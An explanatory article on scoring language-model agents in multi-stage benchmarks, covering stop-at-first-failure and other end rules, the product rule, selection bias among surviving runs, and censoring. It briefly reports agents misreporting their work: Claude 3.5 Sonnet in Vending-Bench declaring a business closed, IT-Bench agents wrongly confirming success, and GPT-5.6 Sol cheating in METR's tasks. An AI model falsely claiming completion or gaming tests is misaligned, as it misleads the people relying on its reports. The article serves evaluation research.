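# Evaluating language-model agents on multi-stage tasks: stopping after a failed stage, grading stages, and correcting for errors that carry forward

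## What is a multi-stage task, and what can its score mean?

A multi-stage task has several parts, each with its own condition for passing, and the later parts usually depend on the earlier ones. Evaluators use these tasks to test agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, as well as to write text. A mistake near the start can spoil or block everything after it, so evaluators have to decide when to end an attempt that has gone wrong, how to grade each part, and how much credit to give good work that builds on an earlier mistake.

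Terminology varies by author. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge" and asked which terms the field should standardize.

In an invented example, an agent works at a simulated repair desk, and a customer writes that her dishwasher no longer drains. The agent has to (1) find the customer's record, (2) identify the fault, (3) order the part for that fault and (4) book a visit to the address in the record. Stage 3 depends on stage 2, because a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong part. Stage 4 depends only on stage 1, so an agent that has ordered the wrong part can still book a visit to the correct address.

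### The pieces of an evaluation

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent as a language model plus scaffolding, which is software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it interact with its surroundings. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and scaffolding together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also counts the agent's tools as part of what is evaluated. If a repair-desk agent finishes 27 of 100 runs, that score applies to one model with a particular scaffold and set of tools, and the same model might do better or worse with different ones.

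The simulated environment is everything the agent can inspect and change. At the repair desk, this is a customer database, a parts catalogue, an ordering system and a calendar. The environment's state is what these contain at a given moment. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines a task as a prompt, a starting environment, a target final state, a scoring rubric and a program that verifies the result. The agent sees only the prompt and the starting environment, because the rest could reveal the answer. In the repair desk example, the target state would contain one order for the right part and one visit to the right address.

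A stage is one part of the task with its own pass condition. An agent passes a stage by reaching its milestone, a checkable state that marks progress. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for two-armed robots, gives each stage a list of conditions on the state of the environment. Its stage counter never falls, so a robot that reaches a stage by grasping a cube keeps that stage even if it drops the cube a second later. A milestone reached during an attempt may therefore no longer hold at the end.

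A run, also called a "trial", "episode" or "rollout", is one attempt by an agent at the whole task. The end rule is the benchmark's rule for when a run stops. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on editing games inside Roblox Studio, a program for making video games. A run ended when the model stopped calling tools, reached 300 seconds or made 200 tool calls. In 98.6% of the attempts at the core tasks, the run ended because the model stopped calling tools. An early termination is an end that comes before the last stage. The benchmark can impose it, or the agent can choose it, for example by telling the customer that everything is arranged when it has only ordered the part.

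### One run, from output to score

The agent begins with the customer's message and a description of its tools. It writes text, perhaps a sentence about its plan and then a request to search the records for a surname. An action extractor, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, turns this text into an action the simulation can execute. If the extractor misreads the request, the agent may fail a stage it had handled correctly.

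The environment then responds. In the customer-service simulations in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), an agent can send a message or call a tool at each turn, and a tool call may change the state or return information that only the caller sees. The environment is usually ordinary software, but in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) it is a language model that checks that the action exists and that any preconditions are met, works out the result, updates the state and returns a response in the scenario's predefined format. This model has no access to the scoring rubric.

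*AGIBenchmark* separates what the agent did, what changed as a result, and what the agent can observe. Suppose the ordering system times out at stage 3. The agent sees an error, but the order may have gone through, so trying again could order a second pump. Checking the order table would catch the duplicate, which a check of the agent's words would miss. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

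The next step is to grade the stage. For stage 3, a program can compare the ordered part number with the correct one, which is quick and gives the same result every time. Stage 2 is harder to grade because the diagnosis may exist only as a sentence in the agent's output, and there are many ways to say that a drain pump has seized. For such a stage, the evaluator may use a judge, which is a language model that decides whether a stage was passed or how good the work was. Judges are more flexible than fixed checks, but they can give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

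Under one common end rule, the run stops at the first failed stage. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a simulated robot that must leave a building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object there. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets coding agents continue after a failed stage as they extend a software feature in 2 to 10 stages. A hidden check grades each stage, but the agent never learns the result and builds the next stage on whatever code it has just produced.

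Finally, the evaluator repeats these steps and aggregates the results, because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Turkel and colleagues gave every model 16 attempts at every task.

### The product rule

Suppose that 100 runs start at the repair desk and that each run stops at its first failure.

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Runs that pass it | Conditional stage success | Runs that end in failure here |
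|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the record | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 2. Identify the fault | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 18 |
| 3. Order the part | 72 | 36 | 0.50 | 36 |
| 4. Book the visit | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 |

The reach rate of a stage is the share of runs that reach it, which is 72% for stage 3 and 36% for stage 4. Conditional stage success is the share of the runs reaching a stage that pass it, so for stage 3 it is 36 out of 72, or 50%. The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs that start from the beginning and achieve the final goal without help, which is 27% here.

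These quantities hang together by simple counting. Write N₀ for the number of runs at the start and Nₖ for the number that have passed the first k stages. Conditional success at stage k is Nₖ/Nₖ₋₁. Multiply the four ratios, and every count except the first and the last cancels:

N₄/N₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂) × (N₄/N₃) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.27

This is the product rule. It holds even when success at one stage changes the chance of success at another, as Shu and colleagues note for their own version, although people often think it assumes that the stages are independent. If the agent orders the right part for every dishwasher and for no boiler, the 36 runs that reach stage 4 are all dishwasher runs, and 0.75 is the booking success rate for dishwashers alone. The product is still 27 in 100, because 0.75 is the rate among the runs that reached stage 4.

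The rule does need conditional rates. If the evaluator had let all 90 runs with a correct record try the booking, and 72 had succeeded, the booking rate would be 0.8. Using 0.8 in place of 0.75 gives a product of 0.288, which is wrong for these 100 runs. The error is small here, but it can be much larger.

In a real case from Shu and colleagues, their best system attempted 174 full missions and passed the exit stage in 79 of them (45.40%). Of the runs that reached each later stage, 79.75% succeeded outdoors, 52.38% at the entrance of the second building and 21.21% in the search for the object. That left 63, 33 and finally 7 runs, or 4.02% of the 174. Shu and colleagues also tested each stage in separate episodes with its own starting position, where the success rates were 45.5%, 76%, 51% and 40.5%. The product of these rates is about 7.1%, well above the actual 4.02%, mainly because the object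 search succeeded much more often in isolation. Shu and colleagues treat such a product only as a reference point. The separate episodes differ from full missions in starting position, difficulty, history and budget, so the gap alone does not show that chaining the stages caused the loss.

The product gives the share of runs that pass every stage in order. For it to equal the end-to-end success rate, passing every stage in order must also be equivalent to achieving the goal. Højmark and colleagues state this assumption when they write the rule in terms of probabilities. Stopping each run at its first failure guarantees that the assumption holds. If runs continue after a failure, stage results and the final outcome can disagree in either direction. Wang and colleagues test the complete feature again on the final code, and 14 of the 525 runs that had failed some stage passed this test. It was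 failed by 69 of the 273 runs that had passed the check on their last stage.

### Three questions behind one score

People who read a benchmark score may want to know how often the agent finishes the task unaided, how good it is at each stage, or where it goes wrong. The end-to-end success rate measures how often the agent finishes, and a manager who wants to leave the repair desk unattended needs little else. Conditional stage success gives evidence of skill at each stage, but only for the runs that reached it. The number of runs that first fail at each stage, shown in the last column of the table, is the natural measure of where the agent goes wrong.

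A stage's failure count depends on how many runs reach it as well as on the agent's skill. At the repair desk, the agent is slightly worse at booking visits (0.75) than at identifying faults (0.80), yet fault-finding ends 18 runs and booking only 9, because far fewer runs reach booking. Jülg and colleagues report conditional rates so that early failures do not hide a hard late stage. Failure counts also don't show which improvement would help most. With the other rates unchanged, perfect fault-finding would raise the number of finished runs from 27 to about 34, while perfect booking would raise it to 36.

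Knowing where a run first failed also doesn't explain why it failed. A run may fail at stage 3 because the agent misread the catalogue, or because a lenient judge passed an earlier diagnosis that was subtly wrong. *DynSTEER* (2026) grades the stretch of work leading to each milestone, arguing that a score for the whole run obscures where the mistake lies, while a score for a single action leaves out the context needed to assess it.

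Wang and colleagues' results show how far the answers can diverge on real tasks. Across ten coding agents and 73 tasks, only 28.5% of runs produced a complete working feature, but the agents passed 62.7% of first stages and, when all earlier stages had passed, 70.1% of later ones. Some of that 70.1% must reflect selection, since easier tasks and stronger agents are more likely to get that far, but the results show no sign that skill collapses at the later stages. The low completion rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents are bad at extending code. Most unsuccessful runs first failed at the first or second stage: 36.2% of all runs failed the first and never recovered, 20.7% first failed at the second, and only 13.2% first failed later.

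No single number can show all of this. An agent that finds the right record in only 27 of 100 runs, but makes no mistakes after that, has the same end-to-end success rate as the agent in the table, with quite different faults. Jülg and colleagues report a similar case on a three-stage task called Hinge-Chest, where two robot-control systems, ACT and π0.5, each succeeded in 26.7% of 300 simulated attempts. On average, ACT got 55% of the way through the task and π0.5 got 39%, and the two systems had their lowest pass rates at different stages.

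Averaging partial credit does not solve the problem. If each repair-desk run earns a quarter point for every stage passed before its first failure, the 100 runs in the table average 56%. Another agent could also average 56% without finishing any runs, if all 100 passed stages 1 and 2, 25 passed stage 3 and none booked a visit. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports accuracy over all steps, the share of steps completed before the first error, and all-or-nothing success as separate scores. In that paper, a run that completes every expected step but then takes further actions scores 1.0 on steps before the first error and zero on success.

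Shu and colleagues recommend publishing the number of runs remaining at each stage alongside the rates. For the repair desk, these are 100, 90, 72, 36 and 27, and a reader can work out every rate in the table from them. Of the 90 runs that found the right record, 54 stopped before the agent tried to book a visit, although each already had the address it needed. The counts don't show whether the agent could have booked a visit in those runs.

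## What should happen when an agent fails a stage?

In 54 of the repair-desk runs, an end rule stopped the agent before it could try to book a visit, which a different rule would have allowed. Suppose that in one of these runs the agent finds the right record but fails stage 2 by concluding that the dishwasher has a blocked drain hose when the drain pump has seized. The table shows how that run might go under six end rules.

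| End rule | What happens after the wrong diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | The run ends before the agent can order a part or book a visit. | Passes stage 1 only |
| Continue in the damaged state | The agent orders a hose and books a visit to the right address. | Passes stages 1 and 4 |
| Retry from the same point | The evaluator tells the agent that the diagnosis is wrong. The agent tries again, names the pump and carries on. | Passes all four, with one retry |
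| Return to a checkpoint | The evaluator restores the desk as it stood after stage 1. The agent makes a new diagnosis, this time the right one, and carries on. | Passes all four, with one restart |
| Repair the state and continue | The evaluator replaces the diagnosis with the right one. The agent orders a pump and books the visit. | Passes stages 1, 3 and 4 |
| Run until the budget is spent | The agent orders a hose, rereads the customer's message, cancels the hose and orders a pump before its tool calls run out. | Correct final state |

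### What each rule measures

Stopping at the first failure measures how far an agent gets without a mistake. This rule requires the least work, because nothing is run or graded after a failure. Grading is also simple, because every stage starts from a result that has passed its check. But the evaluator doesn't learn how the agent would have done on the later stages, including whether it would have caught its own error.

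If the run continues in the damaged state, the evaluator sees what an unattended agent would leave behind. Here, a technician would arrive at the right address with the wrong part. But a hose is the correct part for a blocked hose, so failing stage 3 is weak evidence about the agent's skill at ordering. Full-length runs also cost more, and the grader has to handle states its designers may not have foreseen.

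Under a retry rule, the agent attempts the failed stage again from its current state, usually knowing that its last attempt was wrong. This tests whether the agent can use an error message, but the message also gives away information. An agent with no skill at diagnosis that guesses among five plausible faults, without repeating itself, will find the right one within three tries 60% of the time. Unless the evaluator also reports first tries separately, readers can't tell from the score whether the agent is guessing or is good at diagnosis. Repeating a diagnosis does no harm, but retries work badly for stages with lasting effects, such as ordering a part, where a second attempt means that two parts are shipped.

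Returning the agent to a checkpoint avoids the double order, because restoring a saved copy of the environment removes the first order. The evaluator must also decide whether the agent keeps its record of the failed attempt. Without that record, the agent just attempts the stage again from scratch. Stage 2 has a success rate of 0.8, so if the attempts were independent, 1 − 0.2² = 96% of runs would pass it within two attempts. The gain would be smaller if the same difficult faults caused the agent to fail each time. Saving and restoring an environment takes engineering work, and few real tasks can be rewound, so passing after a restore is limited evidence about risk over many attempts.

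The evaluator can repair the state by doing the failed stage for the agent. Every run can then reach stage 4, so this rule yields the most data on late stages. However, a repaired run can't count towards the end-to-end success rate because the agent had help. Someone also has to prepare a correct intermediate state for each stage, and that state may be easier or harder than the ones agents reach themselves. After the repair, the agent's conversation may still mention a blocked hose.

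A budget rule limits the tool calls, time, money or simulated days in a run. This tests how much an agent can do within the limit and gives the agent room to correct its mistakes. *AutoVend* (2026), for example, gives an agent 180 simulated days to run a vending business. Each day's prompt gives the current day and the total number of days, so the agent can plan for the end, perhaps by letting its stock run down. The evaluator knows in advance the most a run can use, but a stuck agent may use all of it. An agent that runs out of budget may also have been slow rather than incapable.

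### Stopping at the first failure in practice

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) combines the first rule with a budget for each stage. It contains ten hospital chores for a simulated wheeled robot with one arm. A vision-language model receives camera images and chooses calls such as "pick", "place" or "drive to", which a controller carries out. Each chore has five scored sub-tasks, and the simulation does not reset between them, so if the robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, every later grasp has to shift too.

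A run begins with two unscored warm-ups, in which the model answers a question about a lamp by pressing a YES or NO panel. The prompt for the first scored sub-task lists the calls made by a scripted robot, a hand-written program that can make the same calls as the models and is used to show that a chore can be done. From the second sub-task on, the model has to work out the calls itself.

The model passes a sub-task if the simulation's state meets a list of numerical conditions. The only information it then receives about its grade is the word "passed". If it fails, the run ends with no second try. Certain harmful events, such as the robot moving too close to a person, also fail the sub-task and end the run. Each sub-task has a cap on calls, ranging from 12 to 66 in the instrument-counting chore.

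Jena and colleagues treat some runs as invalid rather than failed. If the connection to the model gives no answer after four tries, they discard the run and repeat it. If the model misses a warm-up, they also discard and repeat the run, but only once. If it misses again, they leave the run out of the success rate.

The protocol also has a calibration phase, in which Jena and colleagues settle the design of each chore before they count any results. Claude Opus 5.5 attempts a draft chore three times from each of two starting states. The researchers accept the draft if the median run passes one or two of the five sub-tasks and the scripted robot can complete the chore from both starts. They then test each sub-task that Opus failed on its own, starting from a state saved by the scripted robot and adding one sentence with any facts the agent should have carried over from earlier. Either GPT-6.1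 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol has to pass it. If neither does, the researchers class the sub-task as hard in itself and add hints to its prompt until one of the two models passes. They then freeze the chore and run Terra and Sol on the full sequence.

The isolated reruns are meant to distinguish sub-tasks that are hard in themselves from failures caused by earlier steps. But Opus failed the original run, and the required pass comes from Terra or Sol. A pass therefore shows that the sub-task is feasible from a clean start, but not that the earlier steps caused Opus to fail. A planned control would address this by giving the same model each sub-task both alone and in sequence. Jena and colleagues have also designed a repair rule that would reset the scene to the scripted robot's correct result after a failure and let the run continue. They have not yet reported data from either the control or the repair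 rule.

Their first results come from 15 of 60 planned runs, made outside this staged procedure. Three models each ran once on each of five combinations of chore and starting state. All 15 runs passed the guided sub-task, 8 passed the second, 4 passed the third, and 2 passed both the fourth and fifth. Seven of the 13 unsuccessful runs ended at the second sub-task, the first without guidance. One run per combination is too few to rank the models, and the 100% pass rate on the last sub-task is based on only two runs.

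### Is it better to stop or to continue?

One argument for stopping is that it saves money. The instrument chore allows at most 168 calls over its five sub-tasks, and a run that fails the second can have used at most 30. The savings depend on the model. At list prices, three of the Opus runs on longer chores cost between $5.44 and $12.87 each, while all five Terra runs together cost 51 cents.

Stopping is also realistic when a failure can't be undone. If a hospital robot has crowded a patient's visitor, whether it then lays the scissors straight hardly matters. The argument is weaker for the wrong diagnosis at the repair desk. The benchmark ends that run because its grader has the right answer, but a real repair office has no such grader, so nobody would step in until the technician opened the machine.

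A third argument is that scores after a failure may be meaningless, and two of the Opus runs show when this is true. In the second sub-task of the instrument chore, the robot has to pick up one of two forceps. A card in the first picture names the one to leave. In one run, the robot took the wrong forceps but gripped it cleanly, 0.2 cm from the joint. In the other, it never picked up either. Both runs stopped there with the same verdict. The next sub-task is to lay the forceps on its own outline on a mat. In the second run, the robot had no forceps to lay down, so any score would have been meaningless. The first run could have continued, and because the grader reads the target from the scene as the previous step left it, the score would have given some evidence of how well the model places objects.

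The best argument for continuing is that recovery is itself a skill. Under a stop rule, an agent can still recover within a stage, and Jena and colleagues measured how often this happened. Of 189 failed calls, 168 were followed by a different call and 111 by one that worked, but only 50 of those 111 were in a sub-task that the model eventually passed. An evaluation with a stop rule can't measure recovery across stages, such as when an agent revises its diagnosis because the parts catalogue shows that a blocked hose doesn't fit the symptoms. Such recovery was rare in the coding benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but those agents got no feedback from the checks, and agents that see an error message might do better.

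Continuing after a failed stage also yields more data on later stages and limits the effect of a wrong verdict. Under a stop rule, one wrong "fail" keeps the agent from attempting any later stage. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of correct stages, 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of flawless four-stage runs would end with a wrong "fail". Jena and colleagues acknowledge that no human has audited a sample of their grader's verdicts.

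If the budget allows, evaluators have good reason to let an agent continue after a failed stage, because they can then see how it handles the later stages. They can also calculate the score that a stop rule would have given by finding the first failure in the log, as long as the agent isn't told whether it passed each stage. Stopping is still better when continuing would be expensive or when the failure leaves the agent nothing to work on.

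### When the simulated world ends the run

Some simulations end the task when an agent fails badly enough. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave language models a simulated vending-machine business to run over a long period. It and its successor, Vending-Bench 2, inspired the simulator in *AhaBench* (2026), where the agent orders stock, sets prices and collects cash while dealing with refunds, phishing messages and broken machines. An AhaBench run ends on day 365, or earlier if the agent goes bankrupt (a net profit of −$500) or goes 20 days without a successful order.

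Bankruptcy is part of the task because a real business would face it, whereas the evaluators set the 20-day limit to avoid paying for runs that seem to be making no progress. *AhaBench* reports completion, which means reaching day 365, separately from survival, which means avoiding bankruptcy. A run stopped by the 20-day limit therefore counts as surviving but not as completing.

The evaluators then need a score for the days that never happened. They hold profit at its final value, so that if p(d) is the cumulative profit at the end of day d and the run ends on day T, then p(d) = p(T) for every later day. One of their measures is the average over the year:

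A = (1/365) × [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(365)]

A business that goes bankrupt on day 100 is recorded at −$500 for each of the remaining 265 days, which lowers its average by about $363. Bankruptcy on day 300 leaves 65 such days and lowers the average by about $89. The final profit is −$500 in both cases, so only the average shows that one business lasted much longer. Holding the value constant is less natural for a run that ends at the 20-day limit. If the business has made $400 by then, it is recorded at $400 for the rest of the year, although an agent that had stopped placing orders might later have lost money, or recovered and earned more.

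### When the agent ends the run

An agent can also give up, or announce that it has finished when it hasn't. The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Vending-Bench* lasted about 18 simulated days. The model acted as though its orders had already arrived, and its instructions to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist and then declared the business closed. The simulation had no option to close the business, so the run continued and so did the fees. At entry 311 of 1,076 in the log, the model emailed a complaint about charges after the "official business termination".

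The largest set of figures on stopping too soon comes from IT-Bench, which tests agents on work such as finding the cause of a software outage. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 run logs with 14 failure types. Three concern how a run ends: stopping too early, not recognising when to stop, and wrongly confirming that the work is correct. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, had trouble with the first two, which increased by 46% and 43% respectively, apparently in failed runs relative to successful ones. It often quit just before it would have solved the problem, or got stuck in a loop. Gemini-3-Flash more often found the right signals and then finished without checking them. Wrong confirmation was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

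These are associations, and one is partly true by definition, because a run that stops before reaching the answer must fail. The classification is also inconsistent. Sebin and colleagues present wrong confirmation as the most prominent "fatal" flaw but later list it among the recoverable flaws. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, a stage-level score alone would not distinguish Kimi-K2 quitting from Gemini-3-Flash declaring success, and these failures need different fixes.

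Sebin and colleagues recommend taking the decision to stop away from the model. Their suggestions include requiring hard evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish, and adding software that detects repeated actions. A strict loop detector could end runs that would otherwise succeed, since more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs in their data contained repeated steps. An engineer may also query the same metric several times to see whether a service has settled. An evidence check reveals to the agent that its work is incomplete each time it refuses to let the agent finish, much as a retry rule does, so the score then applies to the agent and the check together.

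Agents can also misjudge when a single stage is finished. In one hospital chore, Opus 5.5 had to push a drip stand to within 10 cm of a mark. All 17 of its pushes failed, and it called "done" with the stand 63.8 cm away and calls left. Terra and Sol each made one push that reported no error, then used the rest of its 102 calls looking around. Jena and colleagues record all three as failures at the same sub-task, so a reader needs the log to see that Opus ended the attempt itself while the others ran out of calls.

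An evaluator should therefore record both the stage at which each run ended and what ended it. Stopping a run after a failed stage leaves part of that record missing. If the benchmark halts the repair-desk run at the wrong diagnosis, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would have gone on to tell the customer that everything was arranged.

### Invalid runs and a wrong starting point

Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent. Jena and colleagues discarded two runs by GPT-6.1 Sol on the same chore from the same start. The first ended when the project hit its spending limit with OpenAI, and the second crashed because of a software fault that resulted from the first. They raised the limit and made a third run, although they usually allow only one repeat, and Sol failed it at the second sub-task. Sol's published score is one success in five runs. Counting the two invalid runs as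 failures would have made it one in seven.

It makes sense to exclude these two runs, because a spending limit has nothing to do with a robot's skill. Excluding runs for missed warm-ups is more debatable, since the model itself presses the wrong panel. If a run is left out after two misses, the success rate covers only runs in which the model could operate the panel. The same fault can make a run invalid or count as a failure, depending on its cause. If the repair desk's ordering system goes down for maintenance, the run is invalid, but if the agent floods the system with requests until it locks up, the agent has failed. Evaluators should set these rules before seeing the results, and should publish the number of invalid runs with the reason for each.

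The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced this question on December 1, 2026, with its Zero Energy test, a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into and work through unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the test in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt within its budget, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

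GPT-6 Astra's score could be reported as 11 out of 11, leaving out the interrupted run, or as 11 out of 12, counting that run as a failure. The first is the better estimate of its success rate if the fault was equally likely to affect any run. The second is the lowest score the model could have got if all 12 runs had finished. Because the sample is small, the choice matters more than the gap between 100% and 92% suggests. If the runs are independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true success rate is about 76% for 11 out of 11 and about 66% for 11 out of 12.

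Faults also may not affect all runs equally. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. If faults arrive at a steady rate, a run that takes nearly three times as long has nearly three times the exposure to them. Difficult runs tend to be long, so dropping every interrupted run can remove difficult runs more often than easy ones. One missing run out of 12 can't distort the results much here, but in a larger test with frequent faults, the exclusions could make a slow agent look considerably better than it is.

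AISI's other problem affected every run. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. Thesis9 reports that the models had no login credentials but effectively began as intruders with a foothold in the network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also describes access beyond the intended boundary. Repeating one run would not have fixed this, and discarding all of them would have lost a lot of evidence.

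By the product rule, the success rate from outside the network is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of finishing once inside. The 23 successful Astra runs still give strong evidence about the second factor, but almost none about the first. Suppose a bug at the repair desk opened the correct record at the start of every run. If the later stages kept their rates, the agent would finish 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of runs instead of 27%. The error is small only because the agent is good at finding records. If it found the right one a third of the time, its true end-to-end success rate would be 10%, but the test would still give 30%.

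AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is reasonable for work inside the network, but these runs give no lower bound on the models' ability to break in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test runs that start outside the network separately from runs that start with an existing foothold.

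## How should results be read when many runs never reach the later stages?

Of the 100 repair-desk runs, 64 end before the agent tries to book a visit. An evaluator can summarise the runs in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat those 64.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success rate | 27 finished ÷ 100 started | 27% |
| Mean stages passed | (90 + 72 + 36 + 27) ÷ 100 | 2.25 of 4 |
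| Reach rate of stage 4 | 36 reached ÷ 100 started | 36% |
| Unconditional stage-4 score | 27 passed ÷ 100 started | 27% |
| Conditional stage-4 success | 27 passed ÷ 36 reached | 75% |

The unconditional score is the share of all runs that pass the stage, so it counts an unreached stage as a failure. Conditional success counts only the runs that reached the stage. Multiplying the reach rate by conditional success gives the unconditional score (0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27). Under a stop rule, the unconditional score for the last stage equals the end-to-end success rate, because a run can pass the last stage only if it has passed every earlier one.

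### Failed, or never tried?

The agent succeeded in three out of four attempts at booking a visit, but a reader who sees "booking: 27%" may conclude that it is bad at booking. The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent reaches stage 4 in 80 of 100 runs and passes it in 48. It beats the first agent by 48% to 27% if unreached stages count as failures, and loses by 60% to 75% if they are left out. A manager who wants finished repairs should choose the second agent. It is unclear whether the first agent is better at booking, because the 75% and 60% rates come from different sets of runs.

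Based on the counts alone, the first agent's pass rate at stage 4 could have been anywhere from 27% to 91% if all 100 cases had reached that stage. The rate would be 27% if the agent had failed all 64 missing bookings and 91% if it had passed them all. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the missing runs or new data, for example from runs that start at stage 4 in a prepared state.

AISI met this problem in Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology, though a score of zero on the later steps would have suggested that it was.

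METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced a similar choice over attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is over 20 times as long and far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out left several informative long tasks with no data. Cheating is a different problem from an unreached stage, but the evaluator has the same three options in both cases.

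### The survivors are not a random sample

Leaving out the runs that never reached a stage usually skews that stage's results, because the runs that did reach it aren't typical. Whatever makes one stage easy often makes the next one easy too.

Suppose an agent is tested on 50 easy and 50 hard cases. It passes stage 1 in 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, and would pass stage 2 in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones.

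| | Cases | Pass stage 1 | Pass stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 37 |

The observed stage-2 success rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. If all 100 cases had started at stage 2, the agent would have passed 40 easy and 10 hard cases, or 50%. The agent is the same in both calculations, but 90% of the cases that reached stage 2 were easy, compared with 50% of all cases.

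This selection can make a better agent look worse. Suppose a new version also passes stage 1 in 90% of the hard cases but is otherwise identical. Now 90 cases reach stage 2, and 36 easy and 9 hard ones pass it. Conditional success at stage 2 falls from 74% to 50%, although the agent is no worse at either stage and finishes 45 cases instead of 37. A developer who looked only at this rate might reject the better version.

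If the evaluator knows which cases are hard, reporting the groups separately removes the distortion. The stage-2 rates are 36 out of 45 and 1 out of 5, and averaging them with equal weight recovers the true 50%. But five runs carry half the weight in that estimate. One more success among them would raise it to 60%, and one fewer would lower it to 40%. The correction also covers only differences that the evaluator has recorded, so it can't be applied if the log doesn't distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

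### Hazards and censored runs

Statisticians have long dealt with similar data in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until an event such as a death or a mechanical breakdown. For a multi-stage task, the event is the first failure, and stages take the place of time. The hazard at stage k is the share of runs reaching the stage that fail there:

hₖ = failures at stage k ÷ runs that reach stage k = 1 − conditional success at stage k

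The hazards at the repair desk are 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25. Multiplying the values of 1 − hₖ, as in the product rule, shows that 27% of runs survive every stage.

Survival analysis also has a method for runs that end for a reason other than failure. If a server crash interrupts a run at stage 3, for example, the run is censored, meaning that the evaluator knows it survived up to that point but not when it would have failed. A run that fails stage 2 isn't censored, because its first failure is known, even though it leaves no data about booking.

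Suppose the ordering system crashes in 24 of the 72 runs that reach stage 3, before the agent can order anything. Of the other 48 runs, 24 pass stage 3 and 18 of those go on to book the visit. Counting the crashes as failures gives a success rate of 18 out of 100, or 18%. Deleting the crashed runs gives 18 out of 76, or about 24%. This is still too low, because every deleted run had passed the first two stages, while all the runs that failed those stages are still counted.

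The Kaplan–Meier method, which dates from 1958, counts each run at every stage where it got a verdict and then drops it from the later denominators. For these runs, it gives

0.9 × 0.8 × (24/48) × (18/24) = 0.27

which is the rate without the crashes. Repeating each crashed run from the beginning until it ends without a crash would not achieve this. A repeat can fail at stage 1 or 2, where it is safe from the crash, so the expected result is again about 24%. Evaluators who discard or repeat invalid runs should therefore publish the stage at which each one stopped.

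The method assumes that the interruption has nothing to do with how the run would have gone. That is plausible for a power cut but less so for an exhausted budget, because slow runs are often the ones going badly. Treating these runs as censored would therefore overestimate the agent's performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting performance as a function of the computing budget, which lets readers see whether success was still rising when the runs were cut off.

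### Late stages have wide intervals

Fewer runs reach each successive stage, so estimates for later stages are usually less certain. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions and work better with small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula.

| Stage | Passed / reached | Conditional success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the record | 90 / 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
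| 2. Identify the fault | 72 / 90 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 3. Order the part | 36 / 72 | 50% | 39% to 61% |
| 4. Book the visit | 27 / 36 | 75% | 59% to 86% |

The agent could be better at booking than at finding faults, or much worse. The intervals also allow only for chance variation among cases like those that reached each stage. In the example of easy and hard cases, a larger sample would therefore narrow the interval around 74% without moving it towards 50%.

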